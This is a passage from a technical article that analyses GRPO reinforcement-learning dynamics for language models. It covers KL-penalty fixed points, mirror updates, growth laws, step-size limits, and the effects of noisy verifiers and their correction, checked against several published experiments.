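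Mroueh also followed a few randomly chosen test questions through the saved checkpoints. Some rose quickly to 1, some went up and down, and those with a measured p_ref of 0 hardly moved. These patterns resemble the recursion's three kinds of behavior, which is how Mroueh interprets them. Mroueh also computed the predicted fixed point for every test question. The average distance between measured and predicted success fell during training, but only to a limit, which Mroueh attributes to computational and statistical errors.

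The rise from 21 to 37.5 percent agrees with the amplification theorem, but it is weak evidence for this recursion, because any working reinforcement-learning algorithm should raise the success rate above the starting model's. The recursion predicts something much more specific, and the run's result is far from that prediction.

At β = 0.1, every exact round gives log-odds at least 20 higher than those of the reference model. For a question that the reference model solves once in 50 attempts, the log-odds would rise from −3.9 to at least 16.1 after any round, so the chance of a wrong answer would be at most about one in ten million. By the threshold in the earlier table, a fixed point below 1 exists only for questions that the reference model solves less than about once in 440 million attempts. The predicted success probability is therefore 1 for practically every question with a nonzero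 p_ref (own calculation).

The measured change was much smaller. For a single question, a rise from 21 to 37.5 percent would add about 0.8 to the log-odds. A fixed point at 37.5 percent would require β of about 2.5, 25 times the value in the experiment (own calculation). The comparison is rough because the percentages are averages over questions with widely varying success rates, but no reasonable correction would bring 0.8 close to 20.

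The individual curves fit the theory less well than they first appear to. The recursion predicts a rise to 1 for all solvable questions, but the oscillation is hard to reconcile with it. At β = 0.1, the recursion gives a question with p_ref of 0.02 or more a success probability of almost exactly 1 in the first round and every later one, so the probability can't visibly fall. The recursion's swings with p_ref = 0.001 occur at β = 5.

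Something else must have made the measured curves swing, perhaps sampling noise. With 50 answers, the standard error of a success rate near one half is about 7 percentage points, so a question whose true success probability never changed could easily appear to move by 10 or 15 points between checkpoints (own calculation). Training on one question may also have changed the model's answers to others.

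The results for questions that stayed near 0 are also ambiguous. If p_ref is exactly 0, the recursion keeps the success probability there. But a question with p_ref = 0.01 has about a 60 percent chance of producing no correct answer in 50 attempts, and the recursion predicts that its success probability goes to 1 (own calculation). A language model of this kind gives every possible token a positive probability, so p_ref is rarely exactly 0 if a correct answer fits within the length limit. The curves probably stayed flat because groups of 16 seldom contain a correct answer to such a question, so the trainer has no success to reinforce.

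Even the shrinking distance to the predicted fixed points adds little information beyond the average success rate when nearly all of the nonzero predictions equal 1. For a question with a prediction of 1, the distance is its failure rate, which falls whenever its success rate rises.

### Why the measured run stopped short

The simplest explanation is that one epoch is too short. In one pass, each training question gets a single batch of 16 answers, whereas the recursion describes many rounds on the same question, each carried to its optimum. Ten gradient steps at a small learning rate are far too few to raise the success probability from 21 percent to near certainty, and clipping also limits how much the model benefits from moving further in one round. If so, the theory may still be right about where the success probability eventually settles, since the run shows only the start of the process.

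The measurements also came from test questions, on which the model never trained. On these questions, p can change only because the network generalizes from other questions, and the recursion doesn't include generalization. A model could therefore reach the fixed point on every training question and still fail many test questions. Measuring p on the training questions would have tested the recursion more directly.

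The form of the KL penalty is another difference between theory and experiment. With GRPO's own penalty, as Vojnovic and Yun showed, a stationary policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by 1/(1 − A/β), where A is the advantage. For a correct answer A = √((1−p)/p). Adding up the probabilities of all correct answers and rearranging gives a fixed-point equation without exponentials (own calculation):

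p − √(p(1−p))/β = p_ref.

For any p_ref strictly between 0 and 1, this equation has exactly one solution, which exceeds 1/(1+β²). The multiple fixed points of the exponential recursion therefore disappear. The next table compares the two predictions (own calculation).

| p_ref and β | Recursion with the ordinary KL divergence | Stationary point with GRPO's own penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 1 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
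| 0.2 and 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 0.001 and 5 | cycle around 0.0086 | 0.040 |
| 0.21 and 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.994 |

The two forms of the penalty give close results for this question at β = 1, but clearly different results in the other cases with β of 0.5 or more. The choice between them barely matters for the GSM8K run, because at β = 0.1 the solution with GRPO's own penalty puts the success probability above 0.99 for every question the reference model can solve at all. Vojnovic and Yun likewise find that, in the large-group limit, the better of two answers has a guaranteed minimum probability that depends only on β. So the form of the penalty can't explain the measured success rate of 37.5 percent.

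Later runs suggest that the model had not finished improving. Mroueh and colleagues used the same small model and dataset, with 16 answers per question and β = 0.1, but trained for several epochs and replaced the reference model with the latest model after each one. Ordinary GRPO was unstable and peaked at 45 percent on the test questions. Two modified versions reached 50 percent. One left out unanimous groups, and the other sampled from a copy of the model updated every ten steps. The standard deviation across three random seeds was between 0.3 and 3 percentage points, so the gain over 37.5 percent is too large to be seed noise.

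These runs trained for longer, but they also changed the reference model and took one gradient step per batch instead of ten, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of longer training. At β = 0.1, the recursion puts the fixed point near 1 with either reference. Under the theory, then, the old reference wasn't holding success at 37.5 percent, and the extra improvement has to come from more training rather than from replacing the reference.

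Mroueh and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on about 40,000 math questions with β = 0.001. At that β, one exact round would add at least 2,000 to the log-odds of answering each question correctly. After one epoch, the best checkpoints had improved from 29 to about 32 percent on AIME 2024 and from 83 to 87 percent on MATH-500. As on GSM8K, accuracy rose as predicted but stayed far below the predicted endpoint. With such a weak penalty, the result almost certainly depends on the length of training and the model's ability to generalize, and very little on the fixed point.

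In the lay summary of the 2026 version of the original paper, Mroueh writes that experiments on math questions support predictions about when success should rise steadily and when it may stop improving. A run at β = 0.1 can support predictions of a steady rise but can hardly test where success stops improving, since the recursion has no stopping point below 1 for the questions that matter. A better test would use β between 1 and 5, train for many rounds on a small set of questions, and measure success on those same questions. Under an ordinary KL penalty with β = 1, the success probability should level off near 0.68 for questions with p_ref = 0.2 and continue to 1 for those with p_ref = 0.3. With GRPO's own penalty, it should level off at about 0.74 for the second group (own calculation).

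## What happens without a fixed reference model?

A fixed reference model can keep the success probability below 1 because every round of the recursion starts again from the log-odds of p_ref. Many trainers use no reference model, and others penalize KL divergence from the previous round's policy. Mroueh compares versions of GRPO that stay close to the original model with versions that stay close to the most recent one.

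Penalizing only the distance from the previous policy makes GRPO a form of mirror descent, a general optimization method, so the result is often called "mirror" GRPO. The derivation of the success recursion carries over, with the previous policy in place of the reference model:

new log-odds = current log-odds + 1/(β√(p(1−p) + ε)).

With mean-only normalization, the term added to the log-odds each round is 1/β. Under standard GRPO it is at least about 2/β, so the log-odds rise by at least about 2n/β after n rounds. Because the added term is never zero, there is no fixed point strictly between 0 and 1. The success probability therefore converges to 1 from any starting point above 0, and β affects only how quickly.

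The next table compares the two penalties for a question that starts at 0.2, with β = 5 (own calculation).

| Success probability | Fixed reference, standard GRPO | Previous policy, standard GRPO | Previous policy, mean-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| After round 1 | 0.292 | 0.292 | 0.234 |
| After round 5 | 0.281 | 0.684 | 0.405 |
| After round 10 | 0.281 | 0.978 | 0.649 |
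| After round 20 | 0.281 | 1.000 | 0.932 |

In the first round of standard GRPO, both penalties give the same result because the previous policy is the reference model. After that, the fixed reference holds p at 0.281, while p keeps rising in the mirror version.

Some trainers replace the reference model with the latest model after each epoch. This approach falls between the two. If each stage of training between replacements runs until p settles, each new stage has a higher reference than the last. In the example, p would settle at 0.281 in the first stage and 0.371 in the second, and would approach 1 over many stages (own calculation).

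A penalty on the KL divergence from the previous policy has no effect on the first gradient step after sampling. The two policies are still identical at that point, so the divergence is at its minimum of zero and its gradient is also zero. Taking one step per batch and then updating the comparison policy is therefore, in effect, training without a penalty (own calculation).

### Using both penalties

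A trainer can also penalize both distances. Let β_ref be the strength of the penalty toward the reference model and β_prev the strength of the penalty toward the previous policy, and let a = β_ref/(β_ref + β_prev). If training starts from the reference model, the best policy for one round has

new log-odds = a · (log-odds of p_ref) + (1−a) · (current log-odds) + 1/((β_ref + β_prev)√(p(1−p) + ε)).

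At a fixed point the new and current log-odds are equal, and the equation simplifies to

log-odds of p* = log-odds of p_ref + 1/(β_ref√(p*(1−p*) + ε)).

This is the same fixed-point equation as for the reference penalty alone, so the fixed points don't depend on β_prev. The penalty toward the previous policy changes only how the success probability reaches them (own calculation).

Mixing the two penalties does help with stability. If the recursion with the reference penalty alone has slope m at a fixed point, the mixed version has slope 1 − a(1−m), the same formula as for rounds that cover only a fraction a of the distance. With p_ref = 0.001 and β_ref = 5, the reference penalty alone produces a permanent cycle, but adding a second penalty with β_prev of only about 0.15 would be enough to make the fixed point stable (own calculation).

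### An approximation used for large models

The exact mirror update is hard to carry out. With raw marks r, it requires every answer to satisfy

log(π_new/π_old) = r/β − log Z,

and a trainer can try to achieve this by regression, minimizing the squared difference between the two sides over sampled answers. But the trainer has to estimate the normalizer Z from the same few answers, and for small β the estimate is very unstable. Take a hard question, β = 0.1 and groups of 16, and estimate Z for one wrong answer from the other 15. If those are all wrong, the target for the answer is 0 and the regression leaves its probability alone. If one of them happens to be correct, the target is −7.3, which means making the wrong answer about 1,500 times less likely (own calculation).

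The Chinese company Moonshot AI avoids this in training its large language models Kimi K1.5 and K2 by replacing log Z with the mean reward divided by β. The right-hand side is then the mean-only advantage divided by β. In the example, one lucky correct answer now gives the wrong answer a target of −0.67, which would roughly halve its probability.

The replacement is accurate when β is large. For small β it can set targets that no policy could meet. At p = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the target for correct answers is 9, which would multiply their probability by about 8,100, though it can't rise more than tenfold. The regression has to compromise, and Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*, calculated where it ends up. The compromise is the exact maximizer of a different objective:

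expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_old) − (λ/(2β)) · χ²(π ‖ π_old).

The χ² divergence is the average of (π/π_old − 1)² over the old policy's answers, and λ is the number that makes the new probabilities sum to one. Because the ratio is squared, the χ² divergence penalizes large increases in probability much more heavily than the KL divergence does. For right-or-wrong marks and small β, Xu and colleagues show that λ is about βp(1−p). The weight on the χ² term is then about p(1−p)/2, so a penalty remains even as β goes to zero.

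If the update raises the success probability from p to q, the extra penalty is about (q−p)²/2. As q approaches 1, a small further increase in q still adds its full amount to the reward, but the growing penalty cancels a fraction 1−p of that gain. This leaves only a fraction p, so the update is conservative when the model seldom succeeds (own calculation). Consistent with this, Xu and colleagues find that one round multiplies the probability of a wrong answer by roughly exp(−p/β), whereas the exact mirror update multiplies it by 1/(1−p+p·exp(1/β)).

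The table gives the success probability after one round of each with β = 0.1 (own calculation).

| p before the round | Exact mirror update | With the mean-reward approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.996 | 0.26 |
| 0.1 | 0.9996 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.99995 | 0.997 |

Both versions still raise p towards 1 over repeated rounds. The approximation is slower on hard questions but less sensitive to sampling error there.

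Xu and colleagues tested this on competition mathematics, taking 16 gradient steps on each large batch of answers. The regression with an estimated Z was highly unstable and could collapse even with a much larger β, while the mean-reward version trained steadily. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the mean-reward version averaged 17.6 to 19.6 percent on the AIME 2024 and 2025 exams, depending on β, while GRPO averaged 13.8 percent. On a 30-billion-parameter model, the mean-reward version reached 42.6 and 44.0 percent with two values of β, while GRPO reached 32.2 percent.

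These gains probably come more from better handling of old answers than from a better objective. On the smaller model, a plain policy gradient that sampled fresh answers for every step reached 18.5 percent, although it took about 4.5 times as long per token. On the larger model, GSPO, a variant of GRPO that clips whole answers instead of tokens, also reached 44.0 percent.

### Small gradient steps

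If a trainer takes small enough gradient steps instead of solving each round exactly, the success probability follows a differential equation. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derive one in *Rate or Fate?* for the simplest possible model, which has a single adjustable number z, the log-odds of a correct answer, also called a logit. The model answers correctly with probability p = 1/(1+e^(−z)).

A small increase in z raises the log-probability of a correct answer at rate 1−p and lowers that of a wrong answer at rate p. Weighting these rates by the advantages, A₊ for a correct answer and A₋ for a wrong one, and averaging over the model's answers gives the speed of z:

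p · A₊ · (1−p) − (1−p) · A₋ · p = p(1−p)(A₊ − A₋).

The difference between the advantages is 1/√(p(1−p)) in standard GRPO and 1 with mean-only normalization. Since p changes p(1−p) times as fast as z, the two growth laws are

- dp/dt = (p(1−p))^(3/2) with standard-deviation normalization
- dp/dt = (p(1−p))² with mean-only normalization

where t is the learning rate times the number of steps. Rad and colleagues derive the law with the exponent 3/2 as the perfect-verifier case of a theory about verifiers that make mistakes. They write it for the probability of a wrong answer, which changes only the sign. The mean-only law follows from the same formula (own calculation).

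Both equations have exact solutions. For the normalized law, define φ(p) = (2p−1)/√(p(1−p)), which is zero at p = ½ and negative below it. Its derivative with respect to p is 1/(2(p(1−p))^(3/2)), so φ grows at the constant rate of ½ and

φ(p) = φ(p₀) + t/2, or p = ½ + φ/(2√(4+φ²)).

Under the mean-only law, (2p−1)/(p(1−p)) plus twice the log-odds grows at a constant rate of 1. This can't be turned into a simple formula for p, but the time p takes to rise from one value to another equals the change in that sum (own calculation). The table lists the time each law needs to raise p to 0.5.

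| Starting p | Standard-deviation normalization | Mean-only normalization |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.0 | 6.5 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 13.3 |
| 0.01 | 19.7 | 108 |
| 0.001 | 63 | 1,013 |

When the starting success probability p₀ is small, training takes a time of about 2/√p₀ under the normalized law and about 1/p₀ under the mean-only law. A question that the model initially solves one hundredth as often therefore takes about ten times as long with normalization and about a hundred times as long without it.

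Part of the difference comes from a higher effective learning rate, since dividing by the standard deviation at least doubles every step. If the mean-only trainer doubled its learning rate to compensate, it would still take 54 units of time to go from 0.01 to 0.5, which is 2.7 times as long as with normalization (own calculation).

The two laws also differ late in training. Rad and colleagues show that with normalization, the chance of a wrong answer then shrinks as 4/t². Without normalization, it shrinks only as 1/t (own calculation).

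These equations omit the KL penalty, but a weak penalty matters little early in training. In the one-logit model, the penalty reduces the growth rate of z by β·p(1−p) times the increase in log-odds over the reference model. In Mroueh's GSM8K run, where β was 0.1 and the log-odds rose by about 0.8, this would offset only about 4 percent of the reward's effect. Without the penalty, the normalized law takes 1.8 units of time to raise the probability of answering a question correctly from 21 to 37.5 percent, and another 6.4 to raise it to 90 percent (own calculation). One question can't represent a whole test set, but the comparison is consistent with the run being too short.

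### The growth law depends on the parameterization

The exponents 3/2 and 2 are not general properties of GRPO. They depend on taking gradient steps in a particular logit.

Mirror GRPO gives a different law. When β is large, each round changes p only slightly, and it makes sense to measure time as the number of rounds divided by β. The log-odds then grow at the rate 1/√(p(1−p)), which means that

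dp/dt = √(p(1−p)).

The solution is p = sin²(arcsin(√p₀) + t/2), which reaches 1 at the finite time t = π − 2·arcsin(√p₀). Starting from p₀ = 0.2, this happens at t = 2.21, or after about 11 rounds with β = 5. The exact recursion gives a similar result, with p = 0.994 after 11 rounds (own calculation). In the recursion, p never quite reaches 1, because each round adds a finite amount to the log-odds and p = 1 would require infinite log-odds.

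With mean-only normalization, the same limit gives dp/dt = p(1−p), the ordinary logistic growth curve. This table sets the four laws side by side.

| Type of update | Normalization | dp/dt | Chance of a wrong answer late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient steps in one logit | standard deviation | (p(1−p))^(3/2) | falls as 4/t² |
| Gradient steps in one logit | mean-only | (p(1−p))² | falls as 1/t |
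| Mirror update | standard deviation | √(p(1−p)) | reaches zero in finite time |
| Mirror update | mean-only | p(1−p) | falls exponentially |

Dividing by the standard deviation lowers the exponent by ½ for either type of update, while switching from gradient steps to the mirror update lowers it by 1, so the choice of parameterization affects the growth law more than the normalization does.

The two methods behave differently because they limit different things. A gradient step moves z in proportion to a gradient that vanishes as p approaches 0 or 1, so the log-odds change most slowly at the extremes. The mirror update limits changes in the probabilities. Near 0 or 1, even a large change in log-odds barely alters the probabilities, so the log-odds don't slow down there. They rise at a constant rate with mean-only normalization, and fastest near 0 and 1 if the trainer also divides by the standard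 deviation.

Time units don't carry over between parameterizations either. If every possible answer has its own logit, and there are K equally likely correct answers and N equally likely wrong ones, the growth laws keep their exponents but the speed is multiplied by 1/K + 1/N (own calculation). This factor is 0.101 with ten correct answers and a thousand wrong ones, compared with 2 with one of each. If the correct answers or the wrong ones are not equally likely, the factor also changes during training as some become more likely relative to others.

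A real language model uses the same parameters for all questions and answers, so it probably follows none of these laws exactly. The comparison between 20 and 108 units suggests that normalization helps most on hard questions, but the ratio itself is not reliable.

### When a gradient step is too large

All of these differential equations assume very small steps. Suk and Duan (2026), in *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR*, study steps of finite size in any model whose gradients satisfy certain bounds. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.)

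Their central quantity is the gradient gap. Average ∇ log π(y|x) over the model's correct answers, do the same over its wrong answers, and subtract the second average from the first. The result is a direction in parameter space, and Suk and Duan show that

∇p = p(1−p) · (gradient gap).

The gradient gap equals the gradient of the log-odds (own calculation), because a small change in log-odds is the change in p divided by p(1−p). In the one-logit model, the gap is (1−p) − (−p) = 1 at every p.

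Suppose the trainer moves the parameters a distance η in some direction. Suk and Duan call the component of the gradient gap along that direction the gap alignment, Δμ. If η is at most 1/(2√L), the log-odds change by Δμ·η to first order, with an error of at most (L + 8G²)η². Here G bounds the length of ∇ log π for any answer, and L bounds how quickly that gradient changes with the parameters.

If the step satisfies

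η ≤ Δμ/(2(L + 8G²)),

the error can cancel at most half of the first-order gain. Every such step then raises the log-odds by at least Δμ·η/2. If these gains add up without limit, p converges to 1. If the total stays finite and the steps shrink quickly enough, p stays below 1.

When the gradient gap Δμ is constant and the step size is fixed below the threshold, the chance of a wrong answer falls exponentially. The one-logit model also has a constant gradient gap, but its chance of a wrong answer falls only as 4/t², because its gradient steps get shorter as p approaches 1.

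A step in a good direction can still lower p, because answers of the same kind don't all respond equally. Suppose p = 0.5 and an update raises the log-score of every correct answer by η. It lowers the log-scores of nine tenths of the wrong answers by η, but the remaining tenth share features with the correct solutions, and their log-scores rise by 5η. The direction is good on average, since correct answers gain 1.4η more than wrong ones. With η = 0.2, p rises to 0.55, but with η = 1 that small group of wrong answers receives most of the probability and p falls to 0.15 (own calculation).

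Suk and Duan describe this effect with a second-order term, which depends on the variance of the response among correct answers minus the variance among wrong ones. They argue that wrong answers usually vary more, because there are many ways to be wrong, so large steps tend to hurt. The one-logit model has no variation within either kind of answer, and a step in the right direction can't lower its success probability, however large the step is.

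They also construct a problem in which p falls at every step and converges to zero, even though the gap alignment is always positive. This happens at constant step sizes between 60Δμ/(L + G²) and 1/(2√(L + G²)). The lower end of that range is 540 to 960 times the step size that guarantees convergence (own calculation). The theory therefore shows how the threshold scales, but not what happens at step sizes between those two values. The constructed problem is a worst case, so it doesn't show that an ordinary model would collapse at the same step size.

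### Longer answers and higher success probabilities

The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so longer answers have larger gradients. Treating each answer as a single unit would suggest that the safe step size shrinks with the square of the length. By analyzing tokens separately, Suk and Duan reduce this to a dependence on the length itself. In simplified form, their condition is

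η ≲ Δμ · (1−p)/T,

where T is the typical answer length and the symbol ≲ ignores constants. Doubling the length halves the safe step, and so does halving the chance of a wrong answer.

They then compare this condition with the steps two algorithms take. Standard GRPO takes steps proportional to Δμ√(p(1−p))/T. Dr. GRPO, a 2025 variant that subtracts the mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation or by length, takes steps proportional to Δμ·p(1−p).

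Standard GRPO's step scales correctly with length, which may explain why length normalization tends to stabilize training. But the ratio of its step to the safe step grows as √(p/(1−p)). Up to a constant factor, the ratio is 1 at p = 0.5, 3 at p = 0.9 and almost 10 at p = 0.99. Suk and Duan suggest that this overshooting might explain why training often levels off below perfect accuracy.

For Dr. GRPO, the corresponding ratio is pT. It stays bounded as p approaches 1 but grows with answer length, so a learning rate that works for short answers may be too high for long ones. Combining mean-only normalization with division by a typical length would give a ratio of p, which never exceeds 1 (own calculation).

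The explanation for the plateau is still a hypothesis. The condition is sufficient for progress but not necessary. The constructed failure can't confirm the factor 1−p, because p falls throughout that example and never comes near 1. In the full version of the condition, the safe step stops shrinking once the chance of a wrong answer is below roughly 1/(8T), or one in 8,000 for 1,000-token answers (own calculation). Plateaus could also have simpler causes, such as questions that the network can't learn to answer reliably.

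Suk and Duan compared the theory with three GRPO runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using GSM8K and two sets of harder competition problems. They plotted accuracy against the sum of the estimated gap alignment over training, and the points roughly followed the predicted S-shaped curve on all three datasets. This is a fairly weak test because the gradient gap is the gradient of the log-odds, so for small steps the sum should track the log-odds almost by definition. Locating the threshold would require repeating a run at several learning rates and finding where the success probability starts to fall.

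In a smaller simulation, they trained a model on a selection of contexts to pick the best of 100 options and evaluated it on 500 random contexts. Success rose quickly in some evaluation contexts and hardly at all in others. It rose fastest where the gap alignment was close to that of the training contexts. The same probably happens with a language model's questions, where one update can be well aligned for some and useless or too large for others, and the same learning rate applies to all of them.

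## What happens when the verifier makes mistakes?

The equations so far assume that the verifier marks every answer correctly, but real verifiers can reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of such errors. In one set of measurements on MATH-500, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4 percent of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model used as a verifier rejected 16.2 percent of correct answers and accepted 33.6 percent of wrong ones.

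The false-positive rate (FPR) is the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong answer, and the false-negative rate (FNR) is the chance that it rejects a correct one. The true-positive rate is 1 − FNR. The difference between the true-positive and false-positive rates is Youden's index,

J = 1 − FNR − FPR.

A perfect verifier has J = 1, and one that ignores the answer has J = 0. If J is negative, the verifier is more likely to accept a wrong answer than a correct one. In the measurements above, J is 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the language model (own calculation).

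### How errors shrink the advantage

Suppose the errors are random, so that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is correct. The verifier then accepts an answer with probability

v = FPR + J·p,

where p is still the true success probability. A correct answer's average mark is 1 − FNR, which exceeds v by J(1−p). A wrong answer's average mark is FPR, which is below v by J·p. GRPO divides both differences by the standard deviation of the marks it observes, σ_obs = √(v(1−v)). The gap between the average advantages of correct and wrong answers is therefore

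J/σ_obs,

compared with 1/√(p(1−p)) for a perfect verifier. Rad and colleagues derive this formula. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, split the observed variance into three parts:

σ_obs² = J²·p(1−p) + p·FNR(1−FNR) + (1−p)·FPR(1−FPR).

The last two parts come from the errors and are never negative, so random errors can only shrink the gap when J is positive.

With standard-deviation normalization, verifier errors shrink the advantage gap between correct and incorrect answers by the largest proportion on very hard and very easy questions. With 10 percent errors in each direction, J is 0.8. The gap is then 80 percent of its error-free value at p = 0.5, but 26 percent at p = 0.01 (own calculation). False positives keep the marks varying even when the model almost never succeeds, so rare successes lose most of the extra advantage that this normalization would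 otherwise give them. With mean-only normalization, the gap is J at every p.

### Without a penalty, the sign of J decides

For small gradient steps in a single logit and no KL penalty, the growth law becomes

dp/dt = (J/σ_obs)·(p(1−p))².

If J is positive, p rises to 1 from any starting point above 0. Rad and colleagues note that errors in this case slow learning but don't change where it ends. If J is zero, p doesn't change on average, and if J is negative, p falls to 0.

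They estimate that training with J = 0.5 takes about twice as many steps. The factor of two is exact for mean-only normalization, but standard GRPO can slow down more on hard questions. If the verifier rejects 10 percent of correct answers and accepts 10 percent of incorrect ones, standard GRPO takes about 46 units of time instead of 20 to raise p from 0.01 to 0.5, while mean-only normalization takes 135 instead of 108 (own calculation).

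Rad and colleagues tested the threshold by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems, with eight answers per problem and no KL penalty. They flipped the unit test results at random and measured accuracy on 594 other problems after two epochs, averaging five runs per setting. Before training, the model's accuracy was 12.8 percent.

| J | FPR | FNR | Final accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
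| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% | −12.6 |

Accuracy fell, as the theory predicts, but much faster than predicted. At J = −0.1, the growth law makes p fall at most about a tenth as fast as error-free training raises it, so accuracy should have dropped by roughly one point, not 12.6 (own calculation). Rad and colleagues suggest that a failing model may write longer answers that hit the token limit and automatically score zero, which would lower J further.

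The two runs with J = 0.3 also differ, with false positives doing more damage than false negatives. Rad and colleagues relate this to the speed of learning near p = 1, but their formulas imply that false negatives slow learning more there. The chance of a wrong answer eventually falls as 1/t² without false negatives and only as 1/t with them. The advantage gap at the start of training explains the difference better. At p = 0.128, it is 1.56 with false negatives alone and 0.68 with false positives alone (own calculation).

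The runs with positive J still had different accuracies when they stopped, so they can't show that errors leave the endpoint unchanged. Other experiments complicate the threshold. Gupta and Joshi describe one in which random rewards (J = 0) raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about whether clipping, earlier exposure to the test questions or the model's general strength explains Qwen's gain.

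### With a reference penalty, errors lower the fixed point

El Mansouri and colleagues reach an apparently different conclusion. They add random errors to Mroueh's recursion, with its KL penalty toward the reference model, and obtain

new log-odds = log-odds of p_ref + J/(β√(v(1−v) + ε)).

If J is positive, so is the added term, and the success probability stays above p_ref after every round. But the added term is smaller than with a perfect verifier, so the fixed point is strictly lower. El Mansouri and colleagues conclude that longer training can't raise the success probability to the level it would reach without verifier errors.

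With p_ref = 0.2, β = 1 and a verifier that rejects 10 percent of correct answers and accepts 10 percent of incorrect ones, the success probability rises from 0.20 to 0.61, then falls to 0.56 and settles at 0.55. With a perfect verifier, it settles at 0.68 (own calculations).

The errors also remove the fixed point near 1. With a perfect verifier, the standard deviation falls to 0 as p approaches 1, and the added term becomes very large. With this verifier, the observed standard deviation at p = 1 is still 0.3, because the verifier rejects a tenth of the correct answers. The added term can't exceed 2.67, and p can't be above 0.78 after any round. A model that started at p = 0.95 would fall to 0.71 after one round and eventually to 0.55. The false negatives cause this, because if the verifier made only false positives, the observed variance would still fall to 0 at p = 1 and the upper fixed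 point would remain (own calculation).

The proof that verifier errors lower the fixed point assumes that each recursion has only one. When there are several, errors still lower both the lowest and the highest fixed points (own calculation).

The two theories differ because of the KL penalty. In the one-logit model, the reward and the penalty balance when the log-odds exceed the reference model's by J/(βσ_obs). This condition is the fixed-point equation of the noisy recursion with ε left out. Without a penalty, nothing balances the reward, so even a weak positive signal eventually takes p to 1 (own calculation).

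The next table shows the long-run success probability for p_ref = 0.2 as the penalty weakens (own calculation).

| β | Perfect verifier | 10% errors each way |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| no penalty | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Rad and colleagues also analyze a version with a penalty and find a single equilibrium. It is above p_ref when J is positive, equal to p_ref when J is zero, and below p_ref when J is negative.

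### Correcting the gradient

If the error rates are known, a trainer can replace each mark r with

(r − FPR)/J,

whose average is exactly 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. El Mansouri and colleagues adapt this correction from supervised learning with noisy labels. With mean-only normalization, it makes the average gradient equal to the error-free gradient.

Subtracting FPR from each mark and dividing by J has no effect in standard GRPO, because subtracting the group's mean cancels the shift by FPR and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor 1/J. El Mansouri and colleagues instead divide by an estimate of the true standard deviation, which they get by computing the variance of the corrected marks and subtracting the part that the verifier's errors contribute. This estimate is rough in a small group. With five answers, FPR = 0.2 and FNR = 0.1, it gives a variance of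 0.08 if the verifier accepts one answer and 0.37 if it accepts three, although the true variance can never exceed 0.25 (own calculation).

Most of the experiments use Dr. GRPO, the variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Two small models were trained on GSM8K for ten epochs, with five answers per question, β = 0.01 and no clipping. When the verifier made no errors, Qwen3-0.6B reached 74.3 percent accuracy and Llama-3.2-1B reached 65.7 percent. The table gives accuracy in percent when the verifier made random errors.

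| FPR, FNR | J | Qwen, uncorrected | Qwen, corrected | Llama, uncorrected | Llama, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05, 0.15 | 0.8 | 71.1 | 71.8 | 60.1 | 70.6 |
| 0.1, 0.2 | 0.7 | 69.4 | 71.2 | 59.8 | 71.0 |
| 0.2, 0.3 | 0.5 | 65.9 | 70.6 | 53.0 | 68.5 |
| 0.3, 0.4 | 0.3 | 62.2 | 68.3 | 50.2 | 54.7 |
| 0.4, 0.5 | 0.1 | 48.4 | 56.3 | 35.0 | 38.5 |

Accuracy falls steadily as J falls. A likely cause is slower learning within a fixed number of epochs. The lower fixed point can't explain the drop, because with mean-only normalization the recursion adds J/β to the log-odds of p_ref. At β = 0.01 that is 10 even for J = 0.1, which would bring the probability of a correct answer close to 1 on nearly every solvable question (own calculation). Gupta and Joshi point to the fixed budget and the lack of clipping as well as the penalty. In a 50-step test on the Llama model, ordinary PPO clipping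 raised uncorrected accuracy by 6 to 7 points.

The size of the effect also varies greatly between models. On the harder MATH dataset, verifier errors with J = 0.3 lowered Llama-3.2-3B's score by only 0.2 points but lowered Qwen3-4B's by 27 points.

The gains from the correction are harder to explain. After the group mean is subtracted, the correction for Dr. GRPO only divides every advantage by J. The updates from the optimizer, AdamW, depend little on the overall size of the gradient, so the main remaining effect should be to weaken the KL penalty by the factor J (own calculation). That seems too small a change to add 10 or 15 points when β is already 0.01. Three corrected Llama runs even beat error-free training, which wouldn't be expected if the correction only gave an unbiased estimate of the error-free gradient. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as a regularizer.

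Chance may explain part of it. Gupta and Joshi list this work among those whose main results rest on a single seed or a single pairing of model and judge. In standard GRPO, correcting the marks but still dividing by their own standard deviation should change nothing, yet it moved accuracy from 76.5 to 72.8 percent with one reward model and from 72.4 to 73.1 percent with another. The full correction reached 79.1 and 75.2 percent. Those gains of 2.6 and 2.8 points are both smaller than the 3.7-point drop that should have been zero (own calculation).

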